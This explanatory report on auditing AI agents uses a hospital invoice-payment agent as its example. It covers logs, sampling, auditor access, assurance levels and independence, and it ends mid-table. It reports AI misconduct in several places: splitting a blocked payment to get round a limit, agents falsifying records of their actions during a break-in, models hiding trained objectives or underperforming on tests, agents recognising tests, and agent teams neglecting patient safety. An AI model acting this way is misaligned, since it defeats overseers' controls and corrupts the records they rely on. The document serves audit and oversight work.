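An agent may recognise a test however well it is disguised. The provider should therefore use controls that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as a payment limit set by the bank, to limit the damage the agent can do.

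## Audits in deployment, in operation and at retirement

A deployment audit examines how one organisation has set up its agent, including its permissions, the human approvals it needs and the plan for when it fails. The setup matters because a payment limit, for example, protects a hospital only if the hospital has set it correctly. An operation audit examines what the agent has done since deployment and whether it followed the organisation's rules. At retirement, the auditor checks that the agent's logins no longer work and that someone has dealt with its data, its logs and the systems that relied on it.

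### Deployment: is the set-up right for this hospital?

| What to check | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Lists everything the agent's login can do and asks the hospital to justify each item |
| Accountable person | Asks who answers for the agent's payments, then asks that person to explain its limits |
| Human approvals | Plants forged invoices among those awaiting approval and counts how many the clerks reject |
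| Access to data | Logs in as different employees and asks the agent for information they shouldn't see |
| Failure of the approval system | Disconnects it in a test and confirms that large payments stop |
| Fallback | Has staff pay a day's invoices without the agent |
| Logs | Makes a test payment and tries to reconstruct it from the log alone |

Approvals are hard to judge from statistics. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they decide. A low rejection rate may mean that clerks approve everything without looking, or that the agent is reliable and gives them little to reject. Planted forgeries help distinguish these cases. If the clerks reject only 12 of 20 forgeries, the hospital shouldn't treat their approval as a strong safeguard, although the test is so small that the true share they catch could be anywhere from about 36% to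 81%.

To check whether an agent enforces limits on access to data, an auditor could copy a test that IMDA describes, which was carried out at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Testers used seven user accounts with different rights across four areas of the business. From a restricted account, they asked increasingly indirect questions about another area, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those an authorised user received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its instructions to see whether it would fill in the gaps. At the hospital, an auditor could log in as a ward clerk and try to get the agent to reveal a surgeon's salary.

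The fallback needs a trial because people forget how to do work that an agent has taken over. A manual procedure written two years ago may name a clerk who has left or a form that the bank no longer accepts. The hospital also has to decide which payments can wait. Blocking every payment when nobody is available to approve it protects the hospital's money, but a supplier of urgent medicines may need a phone number that someone answers at night.

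### Operation: what has the agent done?

| What to check | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Payments that broke a fixed rule | Runs a program over every payment to check limits, approvals and matching orders |
| Poor judgement | Reads a sample of the agent's work, with more from risky payments |
| Blocked attempts | Looks for payments that succeeded after the agent changed the amount or the payee |
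| Human approvals | Compares clerks' rejection rates and response times with those at deployment |
| Alerts and complaints | Follows several cases from the first warning to the repair |
| Missing records | Compares the bank's list of payments with the agent's log |

The bank's list of payments is especially useful because neither the agent nor its provider can edit it. If a payment appears there but not in the log, the log is incomplete. The auditor should also compare the agent's current settings with those at the last audit, since a material change may call for new tests.

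A hospital has to act quickly on audit findings. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is no time to fully retrain a model when a deployed system breaks the rules. The hospital can lower the payment limit the same day, or require a clerk's approval for the affected suppliers until the provider fixes the agent.

### What the log has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on something an agent has done into five dimensions. A weakness in any one of them can leave the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy.

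| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the invoice agent's log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The supplier, amount and bank account for each payment |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Every detail that a rule mentions, such as who approved the payment |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the employee who set the task to the tool that made the payment |
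| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Suppose the limit blocks the agent's attempt to pay a supplier €7,000, and the agent then pays the same supplier €4,000 and €3,000. In a log of successful payments, these look like two ordinary transactions. The auditor can recognise the evasion only if the log includes the blocked attempt.

Nian and colleagues also prove that nobody can use a log to check compliance with a rule if the log omits a detail the rule depends on. For example, if a rule requires a clerk to approve each payment and the log never records approvals, whether any payment complied is "undecidable", even with millions more entries of the same kind. A law that merely requires companies to "keep logs" is therefore weak. It should require them to list their rules first and then record every detail needed to check each one.

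They distinguish four levels of log integrity. At the lowest, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, the log is hash-chained, meaning each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

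A hospital that controls both the log and the signing key could still rewrite everything and sign it again. Sending the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day would prevent this. None of these methods would detect an entry that was false from the start. Because OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions during the Hugging Face break-in, software outside the agent should write the log.

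### Detect, enforce and recover

Nian and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism that supply this evidence at different times. Before deployment, software can scan code and settings to *detect* gaps, such as a payment tool that doesn't write to the log. While the agent runs, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools can *enforce* the rules by allowing an action, blocking it or holding it for a person, and can record each decision. Afterwards, investigators can *recover* what happened from whatever evidence survives. A scan can't show what an agent will actually do, a checkpoint covers only the actions that pass through it, and investigators can't restore details that nobody recorded.

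The evidence for detection is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. A project with these weaknesses could still keep excellent logs, and Nian and colleagues argue only that projects that neglect basic security are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit.

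The evidence for enforcement is stronger. A checkpoint called Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds to each action, which a hospital wouldn't notice. False alarms could be a bigger burden. If the invoice agent takes ten actions for each of the hospital's 5,000 monthly payments, a 1.2% rate would leave staff with 600 wrongly stopped actions to sort out each month. And because the test included only 48 attacks, up to 6% of real attacks could still get through, even if the tested ones were typical.

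The researchers tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so an investigator can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, its agent-level accuracy fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Accuracy that low might give an investigator a lead, but it couldn't settle a dispute between two providers over a lost payment. The signal also has to be in place before anything goes wrong.

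Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and haven't yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system. Their results mainly support requiring a checkpoint with protected logs, which is fast enough for ordinary use and produces most of the evidence an auditor needs.

### How many actions to read

A program can check every payment against a limit, but some rules require judgement, such as "query any invoice that looks unusual". A person has to read the agent's work to check whether it followed these rules, and nobody can read 50,000 actions a month.

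Suppose that 0.1% of the agent's actions, or 50 a month, break a rule of this kind. If the auditor reads *n* actions at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is a violation, an auditor who reads a random sample of 500 actions has only a 39% chance of finding one. The auditor would have to read 3,000 actions to reach 95%, assuming they recognise every violation they read. If they overlooked half, their chance with 3,000 actions would fall to 78%.

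Suppose that 40 of the 50 violations occur among the 2,500 riskiest actions, such as payments to new bank accounts, payments just below the limit and attempts that followed a blocked one. The violation rate in that group is 1.6%, so a small sample drawn from it is far more likely to contain a violation.

| Actions read | Chance of finding a violation: all actions | Chance of finding a violation: riskiest 5% |
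|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 80% |
| 200 | 18% | 96% |
| 500 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 100%, since the group has only 2,500 actions |

Sampling by risk works better when violations cluster where the auditor can predict. If violations are equally common everywhere, reading 500 actions from the risky group gives roughly the same 39% chance as before. If the auditor has misjudged the risk and only one of the 50 violations is in that group, the chance falls to 20%. Every sample should therefore include some actions the auditor considers safe, to test that judgment.

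If the auditor chose the sample by risk, the report should state that the violation rate applies only to risky actions. Eight violations in 500 risky actions give a rate of 1.6% for that group. The group makes up 5% of all the agent's actions, so it contributes 0.05 × 1.6%, or 0.08 percentage points, to the overall rate. The auditor has to estimate the contribution of the other 95% separately.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, matches review to risk when an agent handles its internal IT requests. The agent resolves the easiest 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these every two weeks. An engineer approves every action in the next 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%. Reviewers of the easy requests read the agent's recorded reasoning, but IMDA warns elsewhere that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent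 did. Reviewers should therefore also check the result, for example whether the right person got the new password.

### Adding chosen trials to the logs

Auditors can't learn from logs how an agent handles situations it has rarely met, however carefully they read them. Suppose the hospital's clerks have dealt with nearly all invoices that announce a new bank account, so only one of the 1,000 invoices in the agent's log does. The hospital now plans to give the agent every invoice, and 10% of them will announce new accounts.

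Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps "audit blind spots". Their method adds a limited number of chosen trials, or probes, to existing logs in order to estimate how well a new agent would perform on average:

1. Count how often each combination of situation and action appears in the logs, and estimate what usually happens next.
2. Use those estimates to predict how often the new agent would meet each combination.
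3. Choose trials that bring the combined data as close as possible to the new agent's expected pattern. Each trial has to follow a path that is possible in practice, since a tester can't place a moving car in an arbitrary position.
4. Run a batch of trials, add the results to the data, and repeat the first three steps. Li and colleagues used three batches.
5. Calculate the average result, giving extra weight to combinations that are rarer in the data than they would be in use.

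The third step uses a measure of mismatch. If *d* is a combination's expected share of the new agent's work and *q* is its share of the combined data, the mismatch is:

Ψ = sum of (*d*² ÷ *q*) over all combinations

A perfect match gives a value of 1. If the hospital's invoices count as two combinations, the old log gives 0.9² ÷ 0.999 + 0.1² ÷ 0.001, or about 10.8. Adding 52 trials with new bank accounts raises such trials to about 5% of the data and lowers the value to about 1.05. If the 52 trials had followed the old pattern, the value would have stayed near 10.8.

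Li and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives: using only the logs, adding partly or wholly random trials, and simply running the new agent. They made the comparison in a small maze, a simulated Moon landing, and a driving simulator with real traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The table shows the error of each estimate. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

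| Experiment | Logs only | Random trials | Running the new agent | Adaptive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: 100 logged runs, 5 trials | 8.81 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Moon landing: 1,000 logged runs, 50 trials | 120.7 | 162.3 | 74.9 | 28.1 |
| Driving: 1,000 logged runs, 50 trials | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

The advantage shrank when the auditor could run many trials. With 200 trials in the maze, running the new agent was about as accurate. In the driving test, with 500 logged runs and 100 trials, running the new agent did slightly better than adaptive probes (1.55 against 1.72), though the difference was within the margin of error. The method is therefore most useful when each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous.

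The method isn't ready for the invoice agent. The auditor has to know how likely the agent is to choose each action in each situation, which is difficult for an agent that reads and writes free text. None of the three experiments used a language model. The method also estimates average performance, which can be excellent even if the agent makes one disastrous payment a year. Li and colleagues leave rare bad outcomes to future work. An auditor can still apply the basic idea by comparing the log with the agent's planned work and, where the log has few examples, running extra tests in a copy of the hospital's system.

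### When several agents share the work

The hospital might later divide the work among an agent that reads invoices, one that matches them with orders and one that pays. Each could do its part properly while none checks the final result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also happens in teams of AI agents. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. The task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had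 to choose between safety and savings.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An auditor therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on different work.

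To find the cause, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, single agents led by an average of 24 points across the models, and differences in the three behaviours accounted for 84% of that lead. The explanation was much weaker for the recommender, where it consistently held for only one model. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

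Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviews focused on safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software. That brought most teams close to the single agent's level, but on the recommender the Opus 4.6 team remained eight points behind. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

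An auditor of a team should ask which agent or person is responsible for the final result, then test the answer by planting a problem that falls between two agents' jobs. For example, the auditor could change a supplier's bank account, which the reading agent might notice even though checking accounts is the matching agent's job. The auditor can then record whether any agent notices the change, reports it and stops the payment. A review step shouldn't count as a safeguard until it has passed such a test. In a hospital, it would also be safer to let the lead agent stop payments but not make them, though the researchers didn't test a lead agent limited in this way.

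### Retirement: has the agent really gone?

| What to check | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Logins and keys | Tries each one, including those of helper agents and the provider's support staff |
| Unfinished work | Looks for scheduled payments and invoices still awaiting approval |
| Dependent systems | Lists every system that exchanged data with the agent and asks its owner what replaces it |
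| Memory and data | Asks the provider for evidence of deletion, including from backups |
| Logs | Reconstructs an old payment without the provider's help |
| Later activity | Checks bank and server records again after the next month-end |

Cancelling the contract doesn't complete any of these steps. A forgotten login may keep working for months, and an attacker who finds it would have the agent's payment rights with no clerks watching. If the purchasing agent keeps sending orders to an invoice agent that no longer exists, suppliers may go unpaid and eventually stop delivering. The second check is worthwhile because a monthly job might not run until weeks after the shutdown.

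The hospital should also copy the logs before it loses access to the provider's system. If a supplier disputes a payment six months later, logs that only the former provider can open may be of little use.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the federal government on technology. In June 2026, it published an addendum on AI agents to its technical standard for government AI (DTA, 2026). Under the addendum, agencies that retire an agent must shut down its processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. Deleting the logs immediately would destroy the evidence for a later audit. The DTA says elsewhere that agencies should capture all information they need for record keeping, so the sensible reading is that they should move the logs to a separate archive and delete them after a set period.

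### Singapore's and Australia's guidance

Singapore published the first version of its framework for agents in January 2026 and expanded it in May. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by MDDI, the country's digital ministry, presents the framework as guidance for organisations that build or buy their own agents.

| | Singapore | Australia |
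|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that deploys agents | Government agencies |
| Wording | Organisations "should consider" measures | Agencies "must" take some measures and "should" take others |
| Deployment | Minimum necessary access, a unique identity for each agent, and approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | A person accountable for each agent's decisions, and confirmation of data quality and security before agencies move beyond early experiments |
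| Operation | Alerts, logs of failures that nobody can delete, and regular checks that human approvals still work | Continuous monitoring of agents' actions and interactions, and a "control tower" to oversee all agents |
| Retirement | Removal of identities that are no longer needed, but no separate section | Secure shutdown of agents and removal of their data, memory and tools |

Singapore's framework is more useful for auditing approvals because it names things to measure and includes examples from companies. Australia's is better on retirement, and its wording is firmer. But the DTA describes the addendum as "best-practice guidance", and many of the detailed measures under its "must" headings are listed as things agencies "may" include.

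Both documents are mainly for the organisation that runs the agent. An outside auditor could turn them into questions but would still have to decide what counts as a good answer. IMDA, for example, suggests that a low rejection rate may be a warning sign, but it doesn't say how low.

### Do detailed logs threaten privacy?

A log detailed enough for an audit may contain suppliers' bank details and patients' names, since a laboratory's invoice can list whose blood it tested. Thieves would value such a log, and a leak becomes more likely as more people can read it. Data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR also require organisations to limit the personal data they keep. Nian and colleagues reply that selective recording, redaction and encryption can reduce the exposure, but they acknowledge that they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

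The hospital can avoid much of the problem for fixed rules. To check a payment limit, an auditor needs the amount, the time, the approving clerk and a reference number, but not the patient's name. The invoice can stay in the hospital's records under the usual access rules, while the log holds only its reference number and a fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The hospital should calculate the fingerprint with a secret key. Otherwise someone could guess a short piece of data, such as an account number, by fingerprinting every possible value until one matched. Keeping invoices out of the log also lets the hospital delete one when the law requires it, without breaking the chain of log entries.

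Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, does something similar with its payroll agent. It keeps salaries and bank details in a protected part of the computer's hardware and gives the agent only reference codes. The system still logs every step, including blocked actions, and outsiders can verify the log.

Detailed records can also expose privacy failures. When Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers read its step-by-step reasoning and found that it sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had received.

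Such reasoning is the hardest part of a log to make private, because personal details can appear anywhere in free text. The DTA recommends replacing the reasoning with a record of the decision when it might reveal sensitive information. That protects people but leaves the auditor with less evidence about why the agent acted. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text encrypted for a short period and open it only to review the sampled actions and any incidents.

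Clerks have a separate reason to object, because a hospital that measures how quickly they approve invoices is also monitoring them. The auditor needs to know whether clerks catch bad invoices, which can be tested with planted forgeries without identifying anyone. The hospital could therefore give the auditor results for the whole team and agree with staff not to use response times to judge individuals.

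## Auditors' access and levels of assurance

A hospital told that an auditor found no fault in the invoice agent should ask what the auditor was able to examine. An auditor who could only send the agent invoices knows much less than one who also read the provider's test results, trained the model further and interviewed the engineers. A law that requires an audit without specifying the auditor's access therefore lets the audited company decide how much assurance the audit provides.

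### Types of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for auditors' access. With black-box access, auditors send inputs and read the outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), and can train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Auditors can also interview staff.

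| Access | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The agent diverted none of 500 test payments | No invoice could make it divert one |
| Grey-box | In 12 of the 500 tests, the model nearly chose the wrong account | Further training couldn't make the model help with fraud |
| White-box | After training on 100 examples of fraud, the model helped to forge invoices | The provider's managers act on warnings |
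| Documents | The provider knew about a failed test before it released the agent | Staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff | Two engineers disagree about who can stop a release | The agent ignores hidden instructions |

Grey-box access can save a lot of testing. Suppose that, for a certain invoice, the model gives a probability of 0.01% to a next word that selects the wrong account. An auditor who sees the probabilities learns this from one run. With black-box access, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The shortcut works only for a single choice. If the model first writes several paragraphs of reasoning, the probability depends on that reasoning, and the auditor has to sample many versions of it.

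Documents can support a strong finding about a company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on the model's use had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. This finding did not establish that the risk was high. For an earlier review, METR (2025) also received written answers and interviewed key employees. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician interviewed by Krywko, considers people the most important source, because auditors with a million documents and nobody to explain them "can't get anything done".

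Auditors also need enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access and substantial information for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result.

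### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal a failure but can't show that none exists, because nobody can try every input. Auditors may also be unable to tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. And a company that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets auditors use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, to calculate an attack instead of guessing one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first calculated on open models. It also lets auditors train a model further to look for abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. In several studies, training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

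Auditors can also study a model's activations, for example to check whether it flatters users according to their politics. If nothing in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of sample answers. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

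*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests show how a system actually behaves, and auditors can use the same method on any model, regardless of its internal workings. These are good reasons to include such tests in every audit, but they don't show that the tests are enough.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find something a model conceals. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and the teams could not repeat the test once they knew the answer. The experiment also used only one objective, which was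 implanted deliberately, and a fault that arises by accident may leave different traces.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such experiments repeatable by using an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The researchers prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

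With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed only black-box access, raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model the openings of many different texts, without the usual chat format, and collected the continuations. No white-box tool did as well. One, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

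Another black-box tool exposed a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. That clue helped the investigator succeed in 29 of 32 runs, while none of the white-box tools helped.

These results weaken the case for tools that interpret activations, but most of Casper and colleagues' argument still stands. The experiment did not test further training, attacks calculated from gradients, or access to training records. The investigator often used its tools badly, and a more capable one might benefit more from them. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite research in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved success by more than 2.1 percentage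 points.

An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, so *AuditBench* is better evidence about how auditors should spend their time than about how much access they should have. It also shows that "black-box access" is too vague a term for a rule. The successful tools needed more than a chat window, so the rule should list the ways auditors may prompt the model.

### When a sound finding misleads

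An auditor with full access to one part of a company can still reach the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four causes.

| Cause | How it could happen with the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the most visible system | The version sold to hospitals is safe, but the provider's support staff use one without a payment limit |
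| Configuration drift: the settings change | The hospital raises the limit after the audit |
| Safe parts, unsafe whole | The model refuses to forge an invoice, but does so when the scaffold splits the job into six harmless-looking steps |
| Boundary mismatch: one entrance is secure and another isn't | Customers' logins are well protected, but an attacker can alter the agent's code on the provider's development server |

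The error can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A model that often accepts forged invoices in a test may do little damage if its bank account has a strict spending limit.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. But an audit that broad can examine each system too superficially. An auditor who divides $500,000 equally among ten systems has $50,000 for each, which may be too little for the most dangerous. It would be better to list every system first, spend most of the money on the riskiest, and name the ones that nobody examined.

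### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much readers can rely on an audit. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with word probabilities and written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
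| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; physical inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

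The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, and the result wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At level 2, they rely mostly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At level 3, they assume only that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At level 4, they assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat.

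| Level | Main methods | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor's own capability tests; brief attacks; document review | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that need strong elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer attacks; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Carelessness; a selective choice of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
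| 3 | Continuous monitoring; full compute accounting; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Several independent teams; checks on the chips; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Their dates for achieving these two levels depend on significant investment. Level 4 is meant for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

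As of early December 2026, no published assessment appears to have met all the conditions of level 2. The closest is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute. The duration and much of the access match level 2, but METR was measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a narrower question than whether the company's safety practices work.

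METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and received non-public information about how the companies monitored them. The assessment was broader than a level 1 audit of a single system, but it lasted only a month, and any company could withdraw without the public finding out.

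Companies therefore already grant much of the access that level 2 requires. To remove the remaining doubt, an auditor would have to publish a report for which it also repeated a sample of the company's own safety tests and confirmed that the tested model is the one in use.

### A level for each stage of the invoice agent

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for frontier developers. The same levels should involve less work and cost less when applied to a small provider or a hospital.

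| Stage | Suggested level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 for the model; 1 for the provider's own training | A fault in the model reaches every customer, and the auditor needs training records to trace it |
| Internal use | 2 now; 3 once it is feasible | Staff may not follow the rules, and danger can build up between visits |
| Release | 2 for the model; 1 for the finished agent | The auditor has to check how the developer tested the model, but can attack the finished agent directly |
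| Deployment | 1 | The auditor can test the hospital's limits and approvals directly |
| Operation | 2 | The auditor has to compare months of records with the rules |
| Retirement | 1 | The auditor can try every login |

The most debatable choice is level 1 for the finished agent, which pays out €4.8 billion a year for 40 hospitals. Level 1 is defensible because a $1 million audit would take almost half the revenue of the ten-person provider in the earlier example, and the bank's limit caps the loss from each payment. If the bank didn't enforce a limit, level 2 would be justified. In either case, the auditor should confirm that the provider sells the version that was tested, a level 2 check that costs little.

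During operation, hospitals can share the cost of an audit. If one $1 million audit covered all 40 hospitals, each would pay $25,000. The auditor could visit six hospitals and use software to check payments at the rest. A level 2 audit might still miss deliberate fraud by the provider, but the auditor could find payments missing from the provider's log by checking it against the bank's own list, without the expense of level 3.

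Charnock and colleagues' scheme would call for more than level 2 at the model's release, because the release depends on the audit. A sensible compromise is to keep level 2 and add white-box access for particular tests, such as training the model further to look for suppressed abilities. The case for level 3 is strongest for internal use, because the attack on Hugging Face developed over about two months and continuous monitoring would have covered the whole period.

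When an agent is retired, an auditor working at level 1 can prove that its login no longer works, but not that the provider has deleted every copy of the hospital's data. The audit report should therefore present deletion as the provider's statement and list the evidence for it.

### Confidentiality against depth

Deeper access increases the harm a leak could do. Even grey-box access can expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. Auditors are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed, but failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

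Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. That comparison is fair for a single auditor, but it is less reassuring for an audit firm that stores several developers' material in one place, where one break-in could expose all of it.

A secure room on the company's premises reduces this danger because the weights never leave the building. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. But the company controls the room, so it could watch the auditor's tests and train its next model to pass them. The auditor therefore needs a computer that the company can't monitor.

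Remote access can also keep the weights on the company's servers. The auditor writes an analysis, perhaps after practising on a mock model, and the servers run it and return the result. But some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone independent has to settle the dispute.

Protected computing aims to let an auditor test a company's model without the company seeing the test or the auditor seeing the weights. The test can run in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must still be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations. For now, rules should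 rely mainly on secure rooms and controlled remote access.

Auditors can have the deepest access even when some of their findings are redacted for the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons not to publish everything. However, redaction may leave readers with a conclusion but not the evidence for it, as happened when Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

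The terms of redaction vary between reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it redacted nothing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

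A compulsory scheme should rule out vetoes and require the auditor to mark every redaction, give the general reason for it and state whether any conclusion depends on the redacted material. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then check whether a redaction protects confidential information or only spares the company embarrassment. If a company refuses access without good reason, they say, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, a provider that won't show the tests the invoice agent failed shouldn't receive a favourable finding based on the tests it passed.

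## Independence and competence of auditors

An auditor with full access can still produce a bad audit if it has a reason to keep quiet about a fault or lacks the skill to recognise one.

### Four questions about independence

An auditor is independent if the audited company can't reward a favourable report or punish an unfavourable one. This depends mainly on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who controls publication, and who decides whether the auditor gets more work. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others, as four possible arrangements for the invoice agent show.

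| Arrangement | Chooses | Pays | Controls publication | Decides on future work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent provider hires an audit firm | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| A regulator assigns the firm and publishes the report, but the provider negotiates the fee | Regulator | Provider | Regulator | Regulator |
| A charity funds an evaluator that the provider invites in | Provider | Charity | Evaluator | Provider |
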